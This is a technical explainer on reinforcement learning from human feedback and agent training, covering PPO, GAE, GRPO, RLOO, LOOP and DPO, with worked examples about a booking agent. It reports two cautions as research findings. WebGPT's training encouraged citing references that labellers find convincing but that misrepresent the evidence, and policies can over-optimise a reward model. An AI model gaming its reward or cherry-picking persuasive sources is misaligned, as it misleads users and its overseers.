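Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Sixty-four attempts use more computing per question. The web is also unpredictable, and an agent that tries many searches can judge them with hindsight, whereas a single run must choose each search before knowing what it will return. Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needed tuning. The imitation model was a strong baseline, because careful tuning had already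 closed much of the gap that the team first saw. The experiment therefore shows that the reward model was useful, but it is weaker evidence of how much reinforcement learning could achieve with a better set-up.

During PPO training, writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in the final score than browsing did, even though browsing took many more steps. The team therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each browsing episode. This roughly doubled how much it learned from a given amount of experience.

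The largest model with best-of-64 sampling beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with demonstrators is more informative because both sides used the same browser and followed similar instructions, while many of the forum's questions attract only a few low-effort replies. Imitation alone would not normally bring a model above 50% against the people it imitates.

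But a supported answer can still be false. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, the model found a source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

### Marking progress inside a run

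DeepMind's agents operated in a simulated 3D house, where a person asked them to fetch things, arrange objects or answer questions. One instruction was to put a toilet roll on the bathtub. Each five-minute session included several such requests.

Pairs of sessions are hard to compare in this setting because they may involve different rooms, requests and conversations, and even sessions that start identically soon diverge. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore had people watch one recording at a time and click whenever the agent made clear progress, such as picking up the right object, or a clear mistake, such as wandering into the wrong room. The raters left about 5.1 million marks over 364,690 sessions, an average of 14 per session.

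The team converted the marks into comparisons between two moments of the same run. Let U(t) be the reward model's estimate of how well the run has gone up to time t. If every mark between t and a later time t′ is positive, training treats the later moment as the preferred one:

P(t′ preferred to t) = σ(U(t′) − U(t))

If every mark between them is negative, the earlier moment is the preferred one, and if the marks are mixed, the pair is dropped. The agent's reward at each step is then the change in U:

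r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to U at the end minus U at the start. An agent therefore gains nothing by picking up an object, dropping it and picking it up again, provided U falls as much at the drop as it rose at the pick-up. (The team used a discount factor of 0.96, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

The agents first learned by imitating people, then trained with a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, the team replayed a person's instructions from recorded sessions at their original times while the agent acted freely. This was practical but limited, because the agent would get no answer if it asked which ball to fetch.

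In live tests, people judged 89% of the resulting agent's sessions successful, which was 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. It beat agents trained only by imitation, including, in recorded test scenarios, one more than twice its size. Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting. That agent did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests people made up themselves. This is some of the clearest evidence from the period that learning the reward from people can be worth the effort, because the hand-written rewards worked as intended but didn't cover what people asked for.

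The team also repeated the loop for requests to build a tower. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the feedback, and then collected 66,000 more sessions with the new agent. The agent from the second round scored higher than people on a set of tower-building tests.

The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. Abramson and colleagues also warn that the method could make agents short-sighted, because it counts every mark equally and relies on raters to recognise progress when they see it. For example, if a tower needs a wider base, taking it apart looks like a mistake at the time, so an agent trained on such marks might not do it.

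### From simulation to real robots

A simulator could run the 2017 agent's 70 hours of backflip practice much faster than real time, but a physical robot would need the full 70 hours, and someone would have to put things back in place between attempts.

Some researchers have responded by finding ways to train with fewer human labels or none. According to the survey of ways to judge robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* (2026), *PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number of labels by pretraining the robot without any feedback. It also updated the rewards on stored experience whenever the reward model changed. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, using comparisons that needed no new human labels. A program paired successful attempts with failed ones, or played part of a successful recording backwards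 so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

Other researchers have used different kinds of feedback. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, had one expert rate the thickness and overall quality of a robot's vegetable peelings. Training on these ratings improved performance by up to 40%, but each test behind that figure had only five trials. The robot model in *π\*0.6* (2025) got better at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes by practising while people labelled its results and stepped in to correct it. This roughly halved its failures without anyone comparing two runs.

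Comparisons can still teach a real robot, but the results depend heavily on what the judge is asked. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to set a table, plate toast, fold shorts and put a cube into a chosen bowl. In one toast run, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use the spatula properly but drop the toast. People have no good answer when asked which run is better overall, so the labels are noisy.

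Torne and colleagues asked them to compare the runs on separate qualities instead, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and for some tasks let them name the qualities themselves. For the toast, people came up with 41 labels. The reward model took a video and the name of a quality, and scored the run on that quality. The team thought PPO needed too much experience to use on a real robot, so they trained the policy to imitate recorded runs, with each run's scores included in the policy's instructions. After training, they put high scores in the instructions to get good behaviour.

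The robot succeeded in 75% of attempts on average when trained with 239 to 325 compared pairs per task. Training on a single overall preference gave a 34% success rate, even though the team collected three to six times as many comparisons for that method. Imitating the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts gave 37%.

The cube task somewhat favors the new method, because a robot can't learn from overall preferences which of three bowls to use on a given day. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, so the gap hardly changes, but each figure is based on only 20 attempts per task. In a simulated task of sorting two objects into boxes, the advantage was much smaller, at 84% against 79%, which is within the margin of error. On the real toast task, the robot trained on overall preferences succeeded in 10% of attempts, while one that only copied the demonstrations succeeded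 in 15%.

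## How does PPO turn the learned reward into behaviour?

A reward model only scores behaviour, so a second algorithm has to adjust the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Christiano and colleagues point out that once the reward model has supplied the rewards, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any algorithm that suits the task can be used.

Developers can replace either the reward model or PPO and keep the other. The WebGPT team used the same reward model with PPO and with best-of-64 sampling. PPO works with any source of reward, and its inventors first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games with programmed rewards. PPO is a policy-gradient method, and each part it adds solves a problem with the basic policy gradient, which takes only a few lines to derive.

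### The policy gradient

Let J be the policy's average return, which training should raise. It is the sum, over every possible run, of the run's probability times its return:

J = Σ P(run) × R(run)

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction in which to nudge the network's weights to increase a quantity fastest. Changing the weights changes how likely each run is, but not the return that a given run earns, so:

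∇J = Σ ∇P(run) × R(run)

Nobody can list every possible run. But the gradient of ln P is ∇P / P, so ∇P can be rewritten as P × ∇ln P, and the sum becomes an average over runs that the agent actually performs:

∇J = Σ P(run) × R(run) × ∇ln P(run) = average of [R(run) × ∇ln P(run)]

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the policy's weights:

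∇J = average of [R(run) × Σ ∇ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, lets the agent act, scores the run, and makes every action in it more likely in proportion to the score. The developer of a booking agent can use it without a formula for how airlines respond.

### From returns to advantages

REINFORCE's updates are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a booking agent has two plans for a request, one that scores 10 and one that scores 8. Both scores are positive, so training pushes up the probability of whichever plan the agent samples. If the worse plan happens to come up more often in a small batch, the update may favour it over the better one.

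The remedy is to subtract a baseline. With a baseline of 9, the plans count as +1 and −1, and training pushes them in opposite directions. This doesn't distort the average gradient as long as the baseline depends only on the state. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so pushing all of them by the same amount cancels out:

Σ π(a | s) × b(s) × ∇ln π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇Σ π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

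A natural baseline is V(s), the average return the policy gets from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be its average return after taking action a in that state. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) reports that weighting actions by their advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise in the policy gradient estimate. This advantage is positive for any action that does better than the policy's average, whereas the advantage in the regret account of human preferences is never above zero.

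V(s) is also unknown, so a second network, called the value network or critic, learns to predict it from the returns the agent has received. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve competition maths problems with the help of Python. With a critic, its accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest rose from 80.4% to 97.3%. When they instead used the average of the last eight rewards on the same problem as the baseline, accuracy ended at 79.8%.

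One source of noise remains. The return after turn 4 of a booking also depends on everything that happens on turns 5 to 30, including luck. The critic helps here too, because its prediction before and after a turn indicates whether the agent's prospects improved:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This estimate doesn't depend on luck later in the run, but it is only as good as the critic. Schulman and colleagues regard that as the worse problem, since more data averages out noise but not a critic's systematic errors. Their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), lets the developer choose a compromise with a number λ between 0 and 1:

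Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just the one-step temporal-difference error. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ).

For example, in a three-turn booking with γ = 1, the critic starts by predicting a score of 0.5. On turn 1 the agent finds a good fare, and the prediction rises to 0.7. On turn 2 it pays for a non-refundable hotel before securing the flight, and the prediction falls to 0.3. On turn 3 it finds another flight that fits the hotel dates, and the run ends with a score of 0.6.

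| Turn | δ | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds a good fare | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 2. Pays for the hotel too early | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 3. Recovers | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

With λ = 1, the estimated advantage of the early payment is only slightly negative because the estimate includes the later recovery. Setting λ = 0 makes the estimate reflect the payment's full harm, provided the critic correctly predicted the risk.

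### A reward that keeps changing

The agents of 2017 were harder to train because their reward model kept learning from new comparisons, so behaviour that earned a high reward early in training could earn less later. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these had already worked on problems with changing rewards. These methods probably worked because they learn from fresh runs, which the latest reward model can score. An algorithm that learns from stored experience has to recalculate the old rewards or learn from outdated ones.

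For Atari they used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which is essentially the policy gradient with a critic. For the robots they used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which also limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept the usual settings for both, except that they adjusted the bonus the robot gets for acting less predictably, because TRPO relies on its small steps to keep the robot trying varied actions, and these may not be enough when the reward changes.

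A critic can help when the reward changes. In a simulation by Hou and colleagues, a language-model judge rewarded one writing style, then a second, then a third. After each switch, training with a critic recovered faster than training that compared each reward with the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards for the old style.

### PPO's clip

A batch of runs gives reliable update directions only for policies close to the one that produced it. But runs are expensive, so developers like to take several update steps from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the plain policy gradient often causes "destructively large policy updates". TRPO prevents them by strictly limiting each update, but it is complicated and doesn't work with some common network designs. PPO gets a similar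 effect with a small change to the objective.

Let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was collected:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

PPO then maximises:

average of min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

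Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 when the agent took it and 0.13 after a few update steps, a ratio of 1.3. If the action's advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6. The clipped term caps the ratio at 1.2, which gives 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, so raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't increase this action's contribution to the objective.

If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and PPO uses the smaller, −2.6. That term still changes with the action's probability, so training keeps pushing the probability back down. A bad action's probability can rise because one network controls all the agent's actions, and an update that helps in one situation may have side effects in another. If PPO used only the clipped term, the objective would be flat at −2.4 and training would not correct the increase.

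| New probability (was 0.10) | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO uses | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no further push |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | pushed down |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | pushed up |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no further push |

The clip removes an incentive but isn't a hard limit, since updates for other actions can still move this action's probability past 0.12. It also does nothing on the first update step from a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1, so a developer who takes only one step per batch is effectively using the plain policy gradient with a critic.

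PPO's inventors compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result any version achieved. With ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without a clip or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, which was negative only because of a very poor score on one task, the half-cheetah. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than the two rival algorithms in 30. By the end of training, ACER, a more complicated rival, led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO's popularity is due at least as much to its simplicity as to its final scores.

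### The KL penalty

The clip measures change from the policy at the start of each batch, so small changes can accumulate. If each batch makes an action 10% more likely, the ratio stays within the permitted range, but after ten batches the action's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.26. After thousands of batches, a language model could be writing text very different from anything the labellers judged.

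RLHF for language models therefore adds a limit on total drift. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and a penalty grows as the trained policy departs from it. For a prompt x and a response y, Ouyang and colleagues maximised:

average of [r̂(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model, that is, from raising its score in ways people don't like.

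Suppose training has made each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely than it was under the reference policy. The log-ratios add up to 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.49 points. This cancels a reward lead of 0.49 over the alternative, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means people should prefer the reply 62% of the time.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes keeping β constant or adjusting it during training to hold the divergence near a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using a β of 0.05 in most runs but 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models, where a weaker penalty gave better results. We would expect this if larger reward models stay accurate further from the reference.

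Ouyang and colleagues found that, despite the penalty, their model got worse at some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. They greatly reduced the decline by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict ordinary internet text, and labellers liked its responses about as much as before.

### Four networks

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, counts four networks in the full PPO set-up:

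| Network | What it does | Does it change during this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes messages and tool calls | yes |
| Critic | predicts the eventual return from an unfinished run | yes |
| Reward model | scores the finished response or run | usually not |
| Reference policy | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no |

For a language model, each of these may have billions of parameters. Ouyang and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score text. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models were sometimes unstable to train, which made them less suitable as critics.

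The critic takes a lot of memory and careful tuning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that it needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and that even small changes to either rate could ruin a run. Later methods such as GRPO and RLOO do without the critic, and DPO needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. But a critic may not need to be large. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept only the first 2 of the critic's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by about 90%, and the agents succeeded more often than with the full critic.

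### One training step for an agent with tools

For a booking agent, one step of PPO goes roughly like this:

1. The agent works through a batch of requests. For each request it writes a message or tool call, reads the reply, and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit on turns. The system records every token and the probability the policy gave it.
2. The system marks which tokens are the agent's own. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, these include its reasoning, its formatting and the token that ends each turn. The instructions, the user's messages and everything the tools returned are not the agent's.
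3. The reward model scores the finished run, and the system places the score on the agent's last token. Every other token gets a reward of zero. In the usual RLHF arrangement, the system also deducts each token's share of the KL penalty from that token's reward.
4. The critic predicts the return at each point where the agent made a decision, and GAE turns the predictions and rewards into advantages.
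5. The policy takes several small steps up the clipped objective, counting only the agent's own tokens. The critic learns from the returns. The developer then discards the runs and starts again with the updated policy.

Masking means ignoring the tokens the agent didn't generate when computing the policy update. The agent's policy didn't choose the tool's reply, so the reply belongs to the environment's part of the run, which drops out of the policy gradient derivation. The agent still reads the masked text, and its next action depends on it, but training doesn't treat that text as the agent's own action.

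Leaving out the mask could have a large effect. Suppose each of 30 turns brings back 1,000 tokens of flight listings. The run then contains 6,000 tokens from the agent and 30,000 from the tools, so most of the update would change how well the model writes flight listings. If a run failed because the cheap flight had sold out, training would make the model less likely to write "sold out", which has no effect on whether seats are available. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes masking as a way to keep the model from learning to predict tool results.

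The critic needs similar care. In a single reply, each state is the previous one plus a token. In a run with tools, the agent's last token on one turn comes just before a block of text that it didn't write. Hou and colleagues argue that asking the critic to predict returns partway through that block adds noise. They skip it, so that the calculation goes straight from the last token of one turn to the first token of the next:

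δ = r + γV(first token of the next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

*Li²SAO* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with no training of either the policy or the critic on tool outputs.

### Tokens or turns?

The alternative to skipping is to treat each turn as a single action. The critic makes one prediction before the turn, and all of the turn's tokens share one advantage. Li and colleagues call this Turn-PPO. They argue that a critic learns more easily when every step has the same form, an agent's whole turn followed by a reply.

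Counting steps in turns rather than tokens also makes discounting usable. In a booking with 30 turns of 200 tokens, a discount of 0.99 per turn leaves about 75% of the final score's weight at the first turn. At the token level, even a discount of 0.999 leaves only 0.25% at the first token. Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO must keep both γ and λ at exactly 1. Hou and colleagues avoid this for λ by moving it closer to 1 as runs get longer, so that the end of a run keeps about half its weight at the beginning.

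Clipping also works differently at the turn level. A turn's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if every token in a 200-token turn becomes just 0.1% more likely, the turn's ratio is 1.22 and the clip applies. Turn-PPO clipped much more often than token-level PPO, and Li and colleagues credit this for its smoother training. The drawback is that all the tokens in a turn get the same advantage, even if the agent reasons well about a trip and then types the wrong date.

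Li and colleagues compared the two on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to targets. Turn-PPO earned more reward in all five comparisons. The gaps were small on WebShop, such as 0.75 against 0.73, and larger on Sokoban, where the biggest model earned 3.74 with Turn-PPO against 2.90. In these and the later comparisons, the rewards came from the tasks themselves rather than from people's preferences, so the comparisons test how well PPO uses a reward but not how well it works when a learned reward contains errors.

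Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on more tasks and tried combining the two. Their token-level version skips tool outputs, as Hou and colleagues' does.

| Task | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward for finishing only | 35% | 78% | 85% |
| Sokoban, rewards along the way | 29% | 79% | 81% |
| ScienceWorld (text-based science tasks) | 41% | 51% | 52% |

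Turn-PPO also did better on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On WebShop, however, the token-level version did better, contrary to Li and colleagues' result.

Hou and colleagues also found that the token level worked better. After 400 steps of training on maths with Python, their token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two turn-level versions scored 87.3% and 85.8%. They used the token-level method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The comparison wasn't quite a test of Turn-PPO, because their turn-level versions took the critic's prediction from tokens inside the turn, and Turn-PPO takes it just before the turn begins. Still, the difference makes some sense, because a move in Sokoban is either good or bad as a whole, while a turn of mathematical reasoning may contain many decisions, some right and some wrong.

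The combination keeps the turn's advantage as the average and uses the token-level advantages only to shift credit within the turn:

Â(token) = Â(turn) + α × (token-level advantage − its average over the turn)

On WebShop, Chen and colleagues' agent succeeded 73% of the time when they subtracted the average, and 55% when they simply added the two advantages. *VAGEN* (2025) combines the two differently, by calculating an advantage for each turn and then passing it backwards through that turn's tokens.

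The advantage of combining is less certain than it looks in the table, because Chen and colleagues used a different α for different tasks. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 60% to 74% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 92% to 80%. Their error margins also come from testing the same trained agent several times, so they don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

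Another of their experiments may help explain why the comparisons disagree. On WebShop, with the small two-layer critic, they trained one agent on token-level advantages and another on turn-level ones. The turn-level agent did better, 68% to 45%, when each critic learned only the kind of prediction its agent needed, but the token-level agent did better, 67% to 60%, when both critics learned both kinds. These are single runs, but the task, the starting model and the size of the critic stayed the same. Whether tokens or turns work better may therefore depend less on the task than on which predictions the critic can learn to make well.

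## Can preference training do without PPO?

PPO's critic takes a lot of compute to run and is hard to tune, and the developer must also choose λ, the clip range and the number of updates per batch. Some researchers keep the policy gradient but replace the critic with comparisons between several runs of the same task. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

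*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models mostly don't need PPO's safeguards against noisy updates, which suit policies that start from random weights. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences, the reward fell as they lowered λ from 1 to rely more on the critic's predictions. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, and across their experiments it had applied less than 5% of the time. A plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rates by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset. However, the experiments covered only single replies, with no tools or users responding along the way.

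### Comparing runs with one another

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has the agent attempt the same task K times. The baseline for each run is the average score of the other K − 1 runs:

advantage of run i = score of run i − average score of the other runs

This baseline doesn't distort the average gradient, because the agent produced the other runs independently.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, subtracts the whole group's average score from each run's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a booking agent attempts a request four times and the runs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores become 1, −1, −1 and 1.

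| Run | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |

Including a run's own score in the average matters little because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so an advantage of 2/3 here becomes 1/2. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first run an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, and it gives the same advantages for scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A small difference among four good runs therefore has as much influence as the difference between success and failure. With a learned reward, that small difference may be entirely due to the reward model's error.

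Both methods give every token in a run the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

If all four runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. This happens most often on tasks that are very hard or very easy for the agent. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will get four identical scores in about 66% of groups, compared with 12.5% for an agent that succeeds half the time. With a critic, the agent could still learn from these runs. If the critic had predicted a 30% chance of success and all four runs succeeded, each would have an advantage of about +0.7.

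In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to skip roughly half of their maths samples in each batch because the answers were all right or all wrong. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to make sure each batch mixes better and worse answers. The developer may then have to generate many extra runs to find usable groups.

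Group methods also require several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy in a simulator, but once a live booking agent buys the last seat on a flight, it can't go back to where it started and try again.

### LOOP

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest 2025 evidence that an agent can learn without a critic. The experiments used AppWorld, which simulates nine consumer apps with 457 functions that an agent can call. In one task, the user owes two friends money for a trip, and the agent must find the amounts in text messages and pay them. A task can take 40 interactions, and programs check afterwards that the agent made the right changes and no others.

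Their method, LOOP, computes advantages as RLOO does but keeps PPO's per-token clipping, which lets it take several update steps from one batch of runs. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 72 tasks, with six runs per task. A run's score was the fraction of checks it passed.

| Training method | Success on normal test tasks | Success on harder test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
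| PPO with a critic | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| RLOO | 57.2% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP, dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does | 61.9% | 39.8% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

Dropping the critic helped, but LOOP's lead over RLOO suggests that PPO's clip is still useful when a developer wants to reuse runs. The clip has to apply to each token. When the team clipped whole runs instead, success on the normal tasks fell to 53.3%, probably because a change in one token's probability can stop the agent from learning from the rest of the run. Clipping each turn as a unit gave 64.1%.

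After training, the agent also read the apps' documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. It looked for the user's roommates in the phone's contacts, whereas before it had sometimes assumed they were the same people as the user's friends on the payment app.

The team tested one trained agent per method five times, so the results don't show how much success would vary if they repeated the training. They report that PPO with a critic was less stable and needed more tuning, so a better-tuned critic might have narrowed the gap. A critic helped a great deal in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but they compared it with an average of rewards from earlier attempts at the same problem. LOOP has a better baseline because it compares runs that the same version of the agent has just produced. None of these experiments compares LOOP with a critic as well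 tuned as the one Hou and colleagues used.

### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

RLOO, GRPO and LOOP still need something to score each run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preferences without a separate reward model. They start from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO, the average of r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

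π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by an amount that grows with that response's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see that this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

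Putting this reward back into the objective gives:

β × ln Z(x) − β × average of ln(π(y | x) / π\*(y | x))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it adds up every possible response. But ln Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

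loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β × ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Training adjusts the policy to lower this loss over the collected comparisons, just as it would adjust a reward model.

Suppose the reference policy offers a traveller itinerary A 25% of the time and itinerary B 75% of the time. If 73% of people prefer A, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward one point higher than B's. With β = 1, the best policy offers A about 47.5% of the time and B 52.5%. The two log-ratios are ln(0.475 / 0.25) = 0.64 and ln(0.525 / 0.75) = −0.36, and they differ by one point, the same as the rewards. The reward difference can therefore be calculated from the policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Because of the KL penalty, the policy still offers B slightly more often, even though most people prefer A.

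Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

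### What changes over many turns

In a run with tools, the probability of the run also depends on the environment's replies. The trained policy and the reference policy face the same environment, so the reply probabilities cancel from their ratio:

ln(P(run) / P_ref(run)) = Σ ln(π(turn | history) / π_ref(turn | history))

A developer can calculate this without knowing how likely an airline was to run out of seats. The normalising term, Z, is harder to remove because the best policy now needs a separate Z for every state, and two runs of the same task usually pass through different states after the first reply. Each state needs its own Z because the probabilities of the actions available there must add up to 1.

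Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, conclude that the normalising terms can't cancel over many turns. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, reach a more favourable result for text generation, where adding a given token to a given state always leads to the same next state. The value of a state s, V\*(s) = β × ln Z(s), is the best achievable return from s after subtracting the KL penalty. The value at the end of one step is the value at the start of the next, so the intermediate values cancel within each run. Only the value of the starting state remains, and it cancels when two runs that begin with the same request are compared.

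If the environment's replies are random, the same calculation leaves an extra term:

total reward = V\*(start) + Σ β × ln(π\* / π_ref) + Σ [V\*(next state) − its average over possible replies]

The last sum measures luck and is zero when each action has only one possible result, so DPO's formula fails because of chance rather than the number of turns. Suppose a booking agent makes the same search in two runs. In one, it finds a cheap seat and buys it. In the other, the flight is sold out, and the agent says so and suggests another date. A traveller prefers the first result, so DPO makes the agent less likely to handle a sold-out flight this way, even if that was the best possible response.

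Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, applied DPO to whole runs of an agent that solved maths problems with Python, and masked the tool's outputs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 51.2% on the MATH benchmark after this training, up from 46.1% with imitation alone. Masking is probably enough here because running the same program nearly always gives the same output. Masking doesn't remove the effect of luck on runs that involve live users or changing prices.

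Shi and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action, rather than changes in its choices within each state. A single normalising constant, Z, then applies to every state. The ln Z terms would still add up to different totals for runs of different lengths, so the method also normalises each run's total by its length. The resulting loss resembles DPO's but gives early turns more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 30 turns, the first turn has a weight of 1 and the sixteenth about 0.17.

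DMPO's gains over DPO were small. With one base model, average reward rose from 0.641 to 0.666 on the shopping tasks in WebShop, but fell from 0.474 to 0.433 on the household tasks in ALFWorld that resembled the training data. DMPO held up better than DPO when the rejected runs were long. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DMPO is an approximation, since its formula calls for a pattern of visits to states that may be impossible for any policy to produce. Some states depend on things the agent can't control, such as whether seats are available.

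A more direct fix is to compare two actions from the same state, so that Z(s) cancels exactly. Khorasani and colleagues did this because existing DPO theory did not cover random environments. Their method beat reward-model methods on a randomised grid task with partly synthetic preferences. The comparison requires the judge to consider where each action will lead, which the regret account of human preferences assumes people do.

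### Agentic-DPO

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preference pairs from recordings of an expert. At each step of a recording, the agent proposes four actions. The method discards any that it can't parse or that match the expert's action, and pairs the most probable remaining one with the expert's. DPO then trains the agent to prefer the expert's action. The agent never carries out its own proposal, so training needs no live environment. The method generates new proposals over five rounds as the agent's mistakes change.

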